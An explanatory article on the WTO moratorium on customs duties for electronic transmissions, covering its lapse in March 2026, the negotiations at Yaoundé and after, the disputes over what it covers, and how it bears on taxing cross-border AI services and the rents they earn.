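# The WTO moratorium on customs duties for electronic transmissions and who captures AI rents

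## What was the moratorium, and what is an AI rent?

The moratorium on customs duties for electronic transmissions was a promise by members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) not to charge them on what crosses a border electronically. A customs duty, or tariff, is a tax that a country charges on an import because it is an import. The WTO is the Geneva body whose members, now 166 of them, agree the rules of world trade. They made the promise in 1998 and renewed it, with two short gaps, until it lapsed on 30 March 2026. They have not restored it, and as of early December 2026 nobody has reported a country charging such a duty.

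The moratorium began with the WTO's *Declaration on Global Electronic Commerce* (1998), which ministers adopted in Geneva on 20 May of that year. It states that "Members will continue their current practice of not imposing customs duties on ...". The Independent reported that 132 member countries supported it. No member charged such duties at the time, so the promise required no change in policy. Ministers added that it was without prejudice to members' rights and obligations under the WTO agreements. They also ordered a work programme on electronic commerce and left their next conference to decide, by consensus, whether to extend the promise.

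WTO members did not define "electronic transmissions" when they adopted the moratorium, and they still have no agreed definition, as Kaukab (2024) points out in *WTO Moratorium on Customs Duties on Electronic Transmissions*. Interpretations range from the signal alone to everything a seller can deliver online.

### Consensus, and two sets of rules

Consensus at the WTO means that a proposal passes if no member at the meeting formally objects. The founding treaty allows votes, but members avoid them. A single member can therefore keep a permanent rule in place by blocking its repeal, or make a temporary promise expire by objecting to its renewal.

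At the Yaoundé ministerial conference in March 2026, 164 members agreed to extend the moratorium to the end of 2030, but Brazil and Turkey blocked the extension, according to the US trade office's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (USTR, 2026). *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) records that both countries did want an extension, but of two years. Because the WTO decides by consensus, this disagreement over length was enough to prevent an extension.

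The October 2026 meeting of the General Council, which runs the WTO between ministerial conferences, also ended without a decision on the moratorium, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. Even members who want to bind only themselves face the same obstacle. Sixty-seven of them have concluded an agreement on electronic commerce that includes a ban on these duties among the parties, but their bid to add it to the WTO rulebook is still blocked, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

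Most of WTO members' obligations to one another are in treaties, two of which matter here. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods. It allows a country to charge customs duties, but the country must file a list of the maximum duty it will charge on each product (the bound rate). It may charge less in practice (the applied rate). Once a foreign good has cleared customs, the country must not tax it more heavily than the same good from a domestic producer.

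The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services such as banking, consulting and telecoms, and uses a different kind of list. Each member names the service sectors it is willing to open and the conditions it attaches. In sectors it has not named, it keeps a good deal of freedom to shut out foreign suppliers or treat them worse than its own. The list also distinguishes between ways of supplying a service. In Mode 1, a supplier in one country sells to a customer in another without either travelling, and Jose notes that many developing countries have promised relatively little under it. Under both treaties, a member must generally treat its trading partners alike, a principle called most-favoured-nation treatment.

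WTO members never settled whether an electronic transmission is a good or a service, and they adopted the moratorium under neither the goods treaty nor the services treaty. Jose therefore classes it as soft law, meaning that a government that broke it would have faced political consequences, but no other member could have taken it to WTO dispute settlement or retaliated on that ground alone. According to Jose, no member broke it, and she suspects this was more because the duty was hard to charge than because members had promised not to charge it.

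### Five taxes on one subscription

A design firm in Jakarta might pay a US company 100 dollars a month for an AI subscription. The firm's staff type requests, and a model in a data centre abroad sends back answers over the internet. Nothing passes through a port, and the US company has no office in Indonesia. If the subscription is a service, this is Mode 1 trade.

The Indonesian government could still tax the sale in several ways. The VAT rate below is real, but the rates for customs duty, withholding tax and digital services tax are invented to illustrate the size of each.

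| Tax | What it applies to | Would an Indonesian rival's subscription bear it? | Yield to Jakarta on a 100-dollar sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs duty | The value of an import | No | 10 dollars at 10 percent |
| Value-added tax (VAT; some countries call it GST) | Consumption, whoever the seller is | Yes | 11 dollars, which a registered business can reclaim |
| Withholding tax | Certain payments to foreigners | No; the rival pays ordinary income tax | 10 dollars at 10 percent |
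| Corporate income tax | The supplier's profit | Yes, on its own profit | Nothing, as long as the supplier has no office there |
| Digital services tax (DST) | Local turnover of large digital firms | Only if it is large enough | 3 dollars at 3 percent |

The moratorium applied only to the first row. The International Chamber of Commerce and the International Trade Centre, a joint agency of the UN and the WTO, state clearly that it covered tariffs and not domestic taxes (ICC and ITC, 2023).

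Indonesia is the only member Jose knows of that has made room in its tariff for a duty of this kind. In 2018 it created heading 99.01 for software and other digital goods delivered electronically, and set the rate at zero. It has since told the United States that it will delete those lines. If Indonesia had charged 10 percent on the subscription and the US company had not changed its price, the firm would have paid 110 dollars before VAT. Indonesia calculates VAT on imported goods from their value plus the duty, and by that method the VAT would have been 12.10 dollars. A registered firm could reclaim the VAT but not the 10-dollar duty, which would have remained a cost.

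Indonesia already collects VAT on purchases like this one. The Directorate General of Taxes appoints foreign sellers of digital products as collectors, for instance when their sales to Indonesian buyers pass 600 million rupiah a year, or roughly 34,000 dollars. An appointed seller adds the tax to its bill and sends the money to the government every month. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, joined the list in November 2025, according to the Directorate General of Taxes' *Pajak Digital Capai Rp44,55 Triliun, OpenAI Ditunjuk Sebagai Pemungut PPN PMSE* (2025). The office removed it in April 2026, calling this an administrative adjustment and giving no reason, according to VNA's *Indonesia removes OpenAI from VAT collection list for digital services*. Another AI company, Perplexity, joined in the same month, which brought the list to 264 firms. By then the scheme had raised about 39.94 trillion rupiah,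 or 2.24 billion dollars.

Sellers that are not on the list no longer escape the tax, because Indonesia has begun to collect it through the buyer's bank. PwC's *VAT collection procedures for cross-border digital transactions* explains the steps set by a finance ministry regulation of 20 July 2026. The bank sends the details of a foreign payment to a clearing company, PT Jalin Pembayaran Nusantara, which has one day to confirm whether VAT is due. If it is, the bank collects 11/111 of the price and passes it on within seven days. The price is treated as already including 11 percent VAT, so on a bill of 111 dollars, 11 are tax and 100 go to the seller.

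The tax office planned to start on 10 September with four state-owned banks (DDTCNews, *SPP-TDLN to Launch, Collection Starts at 4 State-Owned Banks*, 2026), and the system was in use by 10 November (Pratiwi, *Belanja Produk Digital dari Luar Negeri Kena PPN, Begini Cara Sistem Pemungutannya*, 2026). The system needs no cooperation from the seller, because the state tracks the payment and can ignore the transmission.

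This VAT mostly means paperwork for the design firm. PwC notes that a bank statement with the right details counts as a VAT invoice, so a registered business can subtract the 11 dollars from the VAT it owes on its own sales. Households and other buyers that cannot reclaim the tax end up paying it.

Withholding tax is also collected through the buyer. The firm would keep back, say, 10 of the 100 dollars and pass them to its own tax office as an advance on the US company's income tax. Countries typically charge withholding tax on royalties and some fees, and tax treaties often cap the rate, so the tax due depends largely on whether a subscription counts as a royalty, a fee or an ordinary purchase. A supplier with enough bargaining power can also require in the contract that it receive 100 dollars net. The firm then has to pay 111.11 dollars, a tenth of which goes to the tax office, so the buyer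 bears the tax.

Indonesia gets no corporate income tax on a foreign AI supplier's profit. By long-standing treaty practice, a country taxes a foreign company's business profit only if the company has a fixed place of business there, and an AI supplier does not need one. The global minimum tax, which sets a 15 percent floor on the tax rate for large multinationals' profits, is now taking effect in Indonesia, as Kristiaji, Vissaro and Safarina (2026) explain in *Indonesia's tax turning point*. But it gives Indonesia no claim on a group with no company in the country. Jose reports that talks at the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, on moving some taxing rights to the customer's country have stalled.

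Some governments have responded with a digital services tax (DST), which applies to turnover and so doesn't require the supplier to have a local office. The tax is 3 dollars whether the supplier made 40 dollars on the sale or lost money. The United States has threatened retaliatory tariffs against such taxes under Section 301 of its Trade Act, and has sometimes imposed them.

### What counts as rent

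Economists use the word rent for income above what is needed to keep a supplier supplying. An AI rent is income of that kind from AI. The 100 dollars that the Jakarta firm pays might break down like this (the figures are again invented):

- 60 dollars are cost: 35 for the chips, electricity and staff that answer this customer's requests, and 25 as this customer's share of what the company spent on training the model.
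- 10 dollars are the normal return, which is what the company's investors could have earned by putting the same money into another business of the same risk.
- 30 dollars are rent.

The test is whether the company would still sell at a lower price. Taxes aside, it would keep selling at 70 dollars, because it would still cover its costs and its investors would have no reason to take their money elsewhere. It can charge the last 30 dollars, perhaps because no rival has a model as good, or because customers have built their work around this one and would find it costly to switch.

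AI complicates the calculation in two ways. First, the company has already spent the 25 dollars for training. If the price dropped to 50 dollars, it would still be worth answering requests, which costs only 35, but nobody would fund training the next model. A government that looks only at whether today's service survives a tax will therefore overestimate the rent. Second, part of the company's recorded costs may be somebody else's rent. A chip maker with few competitors can charge well above its own costs, and the 35 dollars includes that margin.

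The company's accounts combine the normal return and the rent into a single figure, 40 dollars of profit. Rent cannot be inferred from turnover either, since a supplier that sells below cost earns no rent however many subscribers it has.

Four parties may end up with the 30 dollars: the supplier and its owners, the treasury of the supplier's home country, the buyer, and the buyer's treasury. Suppose the US company books its profit at home and pays a fifth of it in tax there.

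| Case | Owners | US treasury | Jakarta firm | Indonesian treasury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price 100, no tax in Indonesia | 22 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| A rival appears and the price falls to 80 | 6 | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| Indonesia takes 10 and the supplier absorbs it | 14 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Indonesia takes 10 and the supplier adds it to the price | 22 | 8 | −10 | 10 |

Each row adds up to 30. In the second, most of the rent goes to the buyer through competition, without any tax. In the third, 2 of Indonesia's 10 dollars come out of the US treasury, because the company has less profit to tax at home. The fourth leaves the foreign rent unchanged and moves money within Indonesia. Whether a real duty would look more like the third row or the fourth depends on its pass-through, the share of a tax that shows up as a higher price.

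This table depends heavily on where suppliers are based. Kaukab cites an OECD estimate that its member countries accounted for almost three-quarters of digital trade exports in 2018, and Jose describes many developing economies as mainly consumers of what others deliver online. For a government in that position, the gains in the first two columns go abroad, and it can hope to gain only through lower prices for its buyers or through tax.

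The moratorium closed one tax route and did not change the others. On the night it lapsed, the WTO's Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, acknowledged that members could now collect the duties, according to *DG defends “nimble” plurilateral push as e-com moratorium lapses* (Kanth, 2026). How far did the 1998 promise settle who gets the 30 dollars, and does its lapse change the split?

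## Why did the moratorium lapse in 2026?

The moratorium lapsed because WTO members had set an end date for it, could extend it only by consensus, and disagreed about how long the extension should be. Hardly any government at the final talks wanted it to end. Members had renewed it with little argument for most of the time it was in place, and its first two gaps were not caused by a wish to charge duties.

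### Two gaps that members repaired

In 1998 ministers agreed to the moratorium only until their next conference. That conference, in Seattle at the end of 1999, broke up without a declaration, so the moratorium lapsed from 4 December 1999 to 13 November 2001. It lapsed again after the Cancún conference, from 15 September 2003 to 31 July 2004. These dates come from *Unpacking the WTO MC13 Decision on the Work Programme on Electronic Commerce* (2024), a paper by the South Centre, a think tank of developing-country governments.

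Jose explains that both earlier gaps arose because ministers disagreed over other subjects, not the moratorium, and its renewal failed along with the rest of the package. Ministers extended the moratorium retrospectively in Doha in 2001, and the General Council did the same after Cancún, in a decision that Jose dates to 2 August 2004. The South Centre notes that no member introduced a duty during the gaps, which lasted nearly three years in total.

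The General Council renewed the moratorium in December 2019, which kept it in force when the pandemic delayed the next ministerial conference. Members can therefore restore it without waiting for ministers to meet.

### The end dates of 2022 and 2024

In 1998 few products crossed borders online, so the moratorium cost governments almost nothing. By the early 2020s several developing countries believed it was reducing their tariff revenue and limiting their industrial policy. At the Geneva conference of June 2022, India, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Sri Lanka threatened to block the renewal, and members reached a deal only in the last days.

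That deal gave the moratorium its first end date. Ministers agreed that it would expire by 31 March 2024 unless they or the General Council extended it. In the same decision, the WTO's *Work Programme on Electronic Commerce* (2022), they asked the General Council to periodically review the moratorium, including its scope, definition and impact.

Members were further apart before the next conference, held in Abu Dhabi in early 2024. Switzerland and Canada led a group of 21 that wanted to extend the moratorium until the following conference, while South Africa proposed ending it and considering a fund to help poorer members close the digital divide, according to The Annapurna Express' *WTO members discuss proposals on work programme on e-commerce*. Negotiators considered four texts. The 1 March 2024 draft, the WTO's *Work Programme on Electronic Commerce* (2024), offered the objectors continued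 work on electronic commerce with a particular focus on development.

On 2 March, ministers decided that the moratorium would end at the next ministerial conference or on 31 March 2026, whichever came first. They added that "The moratorium and the Work Programme will expire on that date", as quoted by the Third World Network, a campaign group for developing countries.

The 2024 decision changed little in law. The moratorium had always needed a fresh decision to continue, and members could still renew it by consensus. But unlike in 2022, ministers did not mention a possible extension, so an opponent of renewal could now argue that everyone had already agreed to end the moratorium. Jose reports that India and South Africa at first insisted on applying the expiry date.

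Ministers had also tied the work programme to the same deadline. Developing countries could raise their wider concerns about digital trade in this programme, so they too stood to lose something if the talks failed. Jose observes that members on either side could make their agreement to the moratorium or the programme depend on the other.

### What members proposed for Yaoundé

The United States proposed in November 2025 to make the moratorium permanent. By the Yaoundé conference, the proposal had 18 co-sponsors, including Argentina, Japan, Mexico and Switzerland. It defined "electronic transmissions", for the purposes of the moratorium, as both the signal and the content it carries. It did not mention the work programme.

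Other members wanted to keep renewing the moratorium for short periods. Fortnam (2025) reported in *ACP group backs renewal of WTO e-commerce moratorium, more talks* that the African, Caribbean and Pacific Group, a bloc of developing countries, had a draft ready in early November. The group and Brazil both proposed extending the moratorium to the next conference and doing more work under the programme, and neither defined "electronic transmissions".

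On 3 March 2026, members discussed a proposal from Switzerland and several partners for ministers to set up a permanent Committee on Digital Trade, which would build on the work programme (WTO, 2026). Some members were open to a longer or indefinite moratorium, but a few opposed any extension because they wanted to keep their freedom over taxes and policy, according to a summary on eTrade for all, a UN-led website.

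The positions moved a long way in four days:

| Member or group | Before the conference | On the last day |
|---|---|---|
| United States and co-sponsors | Permanent | To the end of 2030, with a decision on renewal at the 2030 conference |
| Brazil | To the next conference | Two years, then an offer of four with a review halfway |
| African, Caribbean and Pacific Group | To the next conference | Four years or more |
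| India | Apply the 2024 expiry date | Four or five years |
| South Africa | Apply the 2024 expiry date | No longer insisted on expiry |
| Turkey | No proposal of its own | Two years |

Much of what is known about the private bargaining comes from D. Ravi Kanth, a journalist whose reports the Third World Network republishes. He relies heavily on anonymous delegates, so his account of who offered what is less certain than the written proposals. He also openly criticizes the US position and the WTO's leadership.

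### The last day

Kamina Johnson Smith, Jamaica's foreign minister, led the talks on the moratorium. At the start of the talks, Kanth called the differences unbridgeable in *Global South opposes US push for permanent e-com moratorium* (Kanth, 2026). The US delegation dropped its demand for a permanent moratorium when it saw how many members opposed it. It then asked for ten years and, in the final hours, for about four, according to the Third World Network and *US, Brazil fail to break deadlock on e-commerce moratorium* (Kanth, 2026).

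Reports describe this last demand as four years, nearly five years or an extension to 2031. Ministers usually meet every two years, so a four-year extension would have carried the moratorium to a conference in 2030. Johnson Smith's draft added a buffer of some months, to 31 December 2030, in case that conference failed to renew it. *WTO talks hit deadlock on eCommerce duties* (2026), a Reuters report in The Star, describes a compromise with a full year's buffer, ending in 2031, but the draft that the conference chair attached to his summary has the 2030 date.

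Brazil wanted to extend the moratorium for two years. Late in the talks it offered four years with a review halfway through, but two diplomats told Reuters that this offer got no support. The German broadcaster DW reports that Brazil wanted four more years, which matches only its last offer.

On paper the two sides were now close, but they still differed over what a review in 2028 could do. If the moratorium needed a consensus to continue after the review, any member could have ended it by objecting, and Brazil would in effect have had its two-year extension. If ending the moratorium needed a consensus, the review would have changed nothing for the United States.

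A deal looked likely for a few hours on Sunday 29 March. Negotiators finished an all-night session with a draft that pointed to a minimal agreement on WTO reform, but Brazil objected to the moratorium text, according to AFP sources cited in Arise News' *WTO talks in Cameroon collapse as Brazil blocks US push to extend*. The Brazilian and US delegations then negotiated alone for much of the afternoon.

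The conference was due to end at 1 pm, but close to midnight Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala told the delegations that the draft was "still missing some important numbers". The chair, Cameroon's trade minister Luc Magloire Mbarga Atangana, closed the meeting in the early hours of 30 March. *MC14 Reactions* (2026), a policy brief, includes both her statement and the chair's summary.

Few ministers were left to make a deal, because many had already gone home. Six months later, Cameroon complained to the WTO that most ministers leave after about two days, before the decisions start. The moratorium was also almost the only substantive decision that members had put before ministers (Trade β Blog, *The WTO conference was worse than we expected*, 2026), so they had little else to make a deal on.

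The United States blamed only Brazil and Turkey for the lapse. USTR counted the other 164 of the WTO's 166 members as agreeing to the extension. That is a fair count of objections but a weaker measure of enthusiasm, since a few members had opposed any extension weeks earlier.

The US account also leaves out that the United States refused a two-year extension. Brazil and Turkey would have accepted one, and most other members had started from a similar position. Each side therefore turned down an extension that the other offered.

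### Brazil's and Turkey's reasons

A Brazilian diplomat told Reuters that Brazil wanted to be prudent and renew the moratorium for two years, as earlier conferences had. The diplomat said that nobody could predict what electronic commerce would be in four or five years, and that this uncertainty affects policy in several countries. Recent experience supports that worry, since ChatGPT did not exist four years before the Yaoundé conference.

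Brazil's foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, gave another reason. News Central's *Brazil's Push Puts WTO Talks on the Wire* reports him saying that no subject had advanced less than agriculture in the WTO's 30 years and that Brazil would no longer accept the stalemate. Brazil is one of the world's largest farm exporters and has long wanted other countries to cut their farm subsidies and tariffs. Digital Business Africa's *WTO MC14 in Yaoundé and E-Commerce* also mentions development and the fiscal sovereignty of developing countries among Brazil's arguments.

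The Brussels think tank Bruegel considers frustration over agriculture the most likely explanation. That frustration probably explains why Brazil objected so late and held out. But before the talks began, Brazil had already asked in writing for an extension only to the next conference, so it did not invent the two-year demand on Sunday as a protest. Its later offer of four years suggests the length was negotiable, at least with a chance to reconsider in 2028.

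Turkey explained its objections, which were mostly legal, at the General Council in May, according to *New GC chair reports no progress on e-com moratorium, WTO reform* (Kanth, 2026). Customs duties apply to goods, and Turkey wanted a definition of electronic transmissions before it agreed to extend the moratorium. It also said that members had not discussed the draft properly at a technical level in Geneva, and that it was unclear whether the moratorium covered internal taxes as well as customs duties. The International Chamber of Commerce and the International Trade Centre had already said that it did not cover internal taxes.

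The lapse made duties on downloads and AI services possible, but it was not a decision to start charging them, since both governments were offering to keep the moratorium in force until about 2028.

### How the renewal became a bargaining chip

Any member whose agreement is needed by a fixed date can ask for something in return. The moratorium came up for renewal at nearly every conference, and the United States badly wanted it renewed, so other governments could try to trade their agreement for things they wanted. The United States could also bargain with things that other members needed from it. By 2026, the bargaining involved at least four other subjects.

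The oldest was a second moratorium, on non-violation complaints about intellectual property. WTO members can normally bring such a complaint against a measure that breaks no rule but takes away a benefit they expected from an agreement. They had promised not to do so under TRIPS, the WTO's treaty on intellectual property. Without that promise, a country with large drug companies could, for example, challenge another country's price controls on medicines even if those controls respected every patent.

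Since 1998, members had renewed the moratorium on customs duties together with one on TRIPS complaints. India and other developing countries wanted the TRIPS moratorium, while the United States wanted the one on customs duties. According to Kanth, the US delegation in Yaoundé refused to extend the TRIPS moratorium, apparently with British and Swiss support. He reports that India would probably have accepted a four-year extension on customs duties in return for a four-year extension on TRIPS.

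African governments faced pressure over the African Growth and Opportunity Act, a US law that lets many products from sub-Saharan Africa enter the United States duty-free. Kanth reports that US officials offered to extend the law only if African members agreed to a permanent moratorium. All the African members except Nigeria wanted to extend both the law and the moratorium for four years, but the United States refused to extend the law for that long.

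India may have been under similar pressure. It had opposed renewal but came to Yaoundé ready to accept a four-year extension, a change the Third World Network attributes to India's trade negotiations with the United States. That account relies on anonymous sources, and the TRIPS promise also gave India its own reason to compromise.

The US government would accept a plan for WTO reform talks only if members extended the moratorium by more than two years, according to Bruegel. BusinessWorld's *US vows to seek WTO alternatives after Cameroon meeting fails to renew* (2026) explains that members also saw the extension as a way to keep the United States committed to the WTO. Brazil used its objection to protest about agriculture. By Kanth's account, the US delegation would accept no demands on that subject.

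These links were intended to bring members to a deal, but they also meant that failure on one subject stopped progress on the others. Members did not adopt the reform plan, and the TRIPS promise and the work programme expired along with the moratorium. Okonjo-Iweala sent the unfinished texts to Geneva as a single "Yaoundé package", so the subjects remained linked after the conference.

Under a permanent moratorium, the United States would no longer have needed to ask for renewals, and every other government would have lost the leverage those requests gave it. Other members therefore had a reason to prefer short renewals even if they had no plans to charge a duty.

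### Did ministers extend it to May?

WTO documents show that ministers did not extend the moratorium, although some news agencies reported that they had extended it to May 2026. In his summary, Atangana said that the moratorium was due to expire at the conference or by 31 March, whichever came first, and that members had come close to an agreement but run out of time. Okonjo-Iweala told delegations on 29 March that the two moratoria and the work programme would expire at the end of the month.

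*WTO talks end in deadlock after Brazil blocks deal on e-commerce duties* (Malheiros, 2026) reports that she confirmed after the close that the moratorium on customs duties had expired. The error probably comes from Atangana's recommendation that members keep working towards a decision by the next General Council meeting, in May. Members had extended the talks but let the moratorium lapse.

The 2024 decision extended the moratorium until the next ministerial conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first. The conference closed on 30 March, so the moratorium lapsed that day. In *MC14 in Yaoundé*, a World Economic Forum article, Junio gives the same date but calls it the first lapse since 1998. It was the third, but the first caused by a dispute over the moratorium itself.

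### The General Council since March

The General Council met on 6 and 7 May. Geneva Watch's *MC14 Decisions Postponed to July GC Meeting* (2026) reports that a draft agenda had already suggested members would put off the main decisions. Turkey unexpectedly announced that it would not block the extension in Atangana's summary, according to the WTO's *General Council chair outlines next steps to build on momentum from MC14* (2026). Kanth reports that delegates applauded. Turkey still had doubts about the definition but no longer thought they justified a veto.

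That left Brazil as the only declared opponent. It kept its position and, according to Kanth, did not speak at the meeting. Clare Kelly of New Zealand, the council's new chair, promised to consult members and report back in July.

The US ambassador, Joseph Barloon, told the council that his government was disappointed with the results of Yaoundé, in remarks published in USTR's *WTO General Council Meeting* (2026). According to Kanth, he said that Washington had been ready to accept a package of four years for the moratorium, a renewed TRIPS promise and a development-focused work programme. It had held this position open until the May meeting and would now work with willing countries. From 8 May, a group of members promised not to charge one another the duties.

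Brazil's agreement may therefore be less decisive than it looks. Even if Brazil now accepted the March draft, members would still need the United States to stand by an offer it had kept open only until May. A promise by a group of members also gives Washington part of what it wanted without a concession on TRIPS or agriculture.

Members did not restore the moratorium at the July meeting either. Kelly announced she would relaunch consultations after the summer. In its statement to the meeting, the EU (2026) welcomed the plan and called a return by all members to the promise "the only viable long-term solution".

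The meeting of 5 and 6 October also ended without a decision. By then the council was spending much of its time on WTO reform. Several small delegations complained that there were too many meetings on reform, and Kelly agreed to review the schedule, according to Trade β Blog. Several members asked for the reform talks to move from procedure to substance.

On 30 November, Okonjo-Iweala told members that substantive negotiations had not yet resumed in any area and urged them to use 2027 to regain momentum, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026). No report of a December General Council meeting had appeared by 5 December. The next ministerial conference is due in 2028, when the two-year extension that Brazil and Turkey wanted would have come up for renewal.

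## Did the moratorium cover AI services?

WTO members disagreed, and no interpretation prevailed. The EU, Japan, the United States and others held that the moratorium covered everything sent over the internet, which would include an AI model's answers. Indonesia held that it covered only the signal carrying those answers, and India and South Africa held that it excluded all services. No judge ruled on the question, because members could not bring disputes over the moratorium. Amon and Krummenacher observe in *Online Tariffs* (2024) that the moratorium's vagueness was useful for a time, since a government could agree to each renewal without accepting anyone else's interpretation.

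### What "electronic transmission" could mean

At the Buenos Aires ministerial conference in December 2017, Indonesia said that the moratorium "applies only to the electronic transmissions and not to products or contents" sent that way. On this reading, a government could not charge a duty on the transmission of a film across the border, but it could charge one on the price of the film. Indonesia also said that the Director-General had confirmed its understanding. According to WTTL's *WTO Debate over Electronic Transmissions*, a 2023 trade newsletter report, the Director-General at the time, Roberto Azevêdo, never clarified the point. Argentina also thought that the moratorium did not cover content, but it wanted members to renew the moratorium.

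*The E-Commerce Moratorium* (2020), a paper India and South Africa sent to the WTO, records the Indonesian statement. It also gives another reading, taken from economic studies, that the moratorium covered digitizable goods: films, printed matter, video games, software, and sound and music. The most detailed study it cites used 49 customs product codes. The two governments disliked this reading because the list would keep growing as more goods went digital, but they did not reject it. They argued that the moratorium did not cover services, because WTO members have always opened their markets gradually, one tariff line or service sector at a time, and a promise that included services would have opened the whole digital economy at once.

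In 2023, 14 members including Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom answered with a much broader reading. They wrote in a paper quoted by WTTL that people commonly understand the term to cover "anything transmitted by telecommunications", from emails and software to blueprints and movies. They excluded physical goods ordered online. The US draft of November 2025 also included content, but Rob Davies, a former South African trade minister, had pointed out that the wording does not specify whether this means goods, services or both, according to Kanth's *US seeks indefinite E-Com moratorium despite domestic tariff agenda* (2025). The 14 members' reading already covered AI services, but shortly before the Yaoundé conference, Goh (2026), in *The Moratorium Trap*, reported trade experts' warnings that the US draft could bring them into the moratorium.

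The EU signed the 2023 paper, but Jose notes that it has also long held a separate view that an electronic transmission can be the supply of a service, and services do not face customs duties. Several trade agreements likewise state that delivery by electronic means counts as a service. On this view, AI services would be duty-free with or without the moratorium.

### Which reading has the better case?

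The 14 members mainly argued that the carrier-only reading would make the moratorium meaningless, because the value lies in what the signal carries and hardly anyone pays for the signal itself. This is a good objection, and India and South Africa themselves accepted that the moratorium would have had little effect on revenue under Indonesia's reading.

Trade agreements offer some further evidence. *Understanding the WTO e-commerce moratorium*, by the OECD economists Andrenelli and López González, found that 100 of the 105 regional agreements with an e-commerce chapter at the end of 2022 included a promise not to charge these duties. Since 2015 some governments have specified that the promise extends to content, and none has specified that it covers only the carrier medium. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2023) found one agreement that comes close, between Japan and Australia, which defines electronic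 transmissions as those made by "electromagnetic or photonic means" and so arguably leaves out the content. These agreements show what governments that like such promises mean by them, but they are weaker evidence of what India or Indonesia agreed to in 1998.

India and South Africa wrote that members had never discussed extending the moratorium to services, but the record is less clear. In September 1998, four months after ministers adopted the moratorium, the General Council gave the WTO's services council a list of electronic commerce issues to examine. The list included customs duties, as Jose's summary of the work programme shows. Some members evidently thought a duty on an electronic service was at least conceivable, but members decided nothing about it.

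The broad reading fits the wording best. Ministers promised to continue their "current practice", which was to charge no customs duties on anything that arrived electronically, whether or not it had previously been sold in physical form. The objectors are probably right, though, that few ministers in 1998 thought they were giving up a duty on something like today's AI services. Even the compromise draft in Yaoundé left the definition open. According to Kanth's *US-led group seeks interim e-com moratorium after MC14 failure* (2026), members were to "seek a common understanding on the scope" after they had renewed the promise.

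### Five AI products under each reading

Members argued mostly about films, music and software, so the answers below follow from their general positions, not from any agreement about AI. A "yes" means that a customs duty on the product would have violated the moratorium.

| AI product | Carrier medium only | Digitizable goods | Everything delivered online | Services never face duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
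| Chatbot subscription | No | No, it is a service | Yes | No duty possible |
| Metered calls to a model | No | No, it is a service | Yes | No duty possible |
| Downloaded model weights | No | Probably, as software | Yes | No duty possible if the download counts as a service |
| Foreign model in a local data centre | No | Probably, but only for the incoming copy | Yes, but only for the incoming copy | No duty possible if the incoming copy counts as a service |
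| AI built into other software | No | Yes for the installed program, no for features that run abroad | Yes | No duty possible |

The Jakarta design firm's chatbot subscription is the simplest case because the firm never owns a copy of anything. A metered call works the same way, except that the firm's own software sends the requests and the supplier bills by the amount of text processed. Neither has an obvious physical predecessor. Andrenelli and López González likewise note that cloud computing has no physical equivalent.

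Model weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. A firm that downloads them can run the model on its own machines, much like a program bought on a disc. In *The WTO E-Commerce Moratorium*, a policy brief from March 2026, Singh notes that a supplier can also put a model on an external drive, so even AI might count as a digital good. A drive sent by post is an ordinary import, and the moratorium never applied to it.

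When a foreign company runs its model in an Indonesian data centre, the weights enter the country once and local customers' requests never leave it. The answers are therefore not imports, so customs duties cannot apply to them under any reading of the moratorium. GATS treats this as supply through a local presence (Mode 3), not cross-border supply (Mode 1). Duties on AI from abroad would therefore give suppliers a reason to move their computing onshore, which a government might welcome.

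AI built into other software is the hardest case for the digitizable-goods reading. A drawing program on a firm's computers is conventional software, but its image generator may run on a server in another country, and the firm pays one price for both. Singh considers the category of digitizable goods obsolete for this reason, and thinks developing countries have harmed themselves by keeping it. While they argued about films and books, he writes, they said little about the AI services that would matter far more. He suggests a footnote stating that the moratorium does not cover digital or AI services. Indonesia also asked for a footnote in 2017, to exclude electronically transmitted goods.

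The reading also largely determines how much revenue the moratorium cost, which is one reason why published estimates are so far apart.

### The worry about services commitments

India's main legal objection to the broad reading concerned GATS, the services agreement. India told members in 2023 that if the moratorium covered anything sent by telecommunications, it covered every service a foreign supplier delivers online, which is most of Mode 1 (cross-border supply). India argued that the moratorium could not alter members' choices about which sectors to open, where GATS gives developing countries particular latitude.

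One of the two fears Jose distinguishes is that other governments would treat the moratorium as a promise to open markets that a member had deliberately kept closed. This fear looks overstated. Andrenelli and López González found that digital trade chapters generally confirm that the usual services rules and exceptions continue to apply. A country that has promised nothing on medical services could ban a foreign AI system from diagnosing its patients and still honour the moratorium, since a ban is not a customs duty. It would lose the milder option of letting the system in and charging a duty.

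The other fear concerns sectors that a member has opened, where it has often promised national treatment, meaning that it will treat foreign suppliers no worse than its own. Other governments might use the moratorium to argue that a duty on a foreign digital service breaks that promise, though they hardly need the moratorium to do so. A charge that a foreign AI company pays and a local rival does not is unequal treatment on its face. A member that has promised national treatment for such services under Mode 1 would risk a GATS complaint even now that the moratorium has lapsed.

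India itself told members that the moratorium could not bring the concept of customs duties into GATS. If customs duties have no place in the services agreement, a government that wants to charge them on AI must first show that AI is a good. Singh reports that WTO Secretariat documents include arguments that customs duties can apply to services, though this is not the normal tradition, and he calls these arguments questionable.

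Much then depends on whether a member has already opened its market to foreign AI. Members wrote most of their lists of commitments in the 1990s, so few can mention AI by name. But Singh explains that many developing countries made generous promises on computer services, including data processing. Some now argue that these promises can't cover AI because it did not exist in its present form at the time.

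WTO case law goes against the argument that older commitments on services exclude AI. In 2009 the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest court, ruled on a US complaint about China's restrictions on foreign music distributors. China said its commitment on the distribution of sound recordings covered only physical recordings. The judges decided that the words were general enough for their meaning to change over time, and that they included music sold online. By the same logic, a commitment on "data processing" would include a model that processes a customer's text.

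A government could still reply that AI is no longer just a computer service. Goh lists finance, healthcare and education among the sectors that AI now serves across borders. A country that opened data processing but kept its legal profession closed might argue that a chatbot that drafts contracts supplies legal services. Nobody has tested this argument in a WTO dispute. A ruling would also be hard to enforce, because the losing government could appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no judges and has not functioned since December 2019.

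### How Indonesia set up its tariff heading

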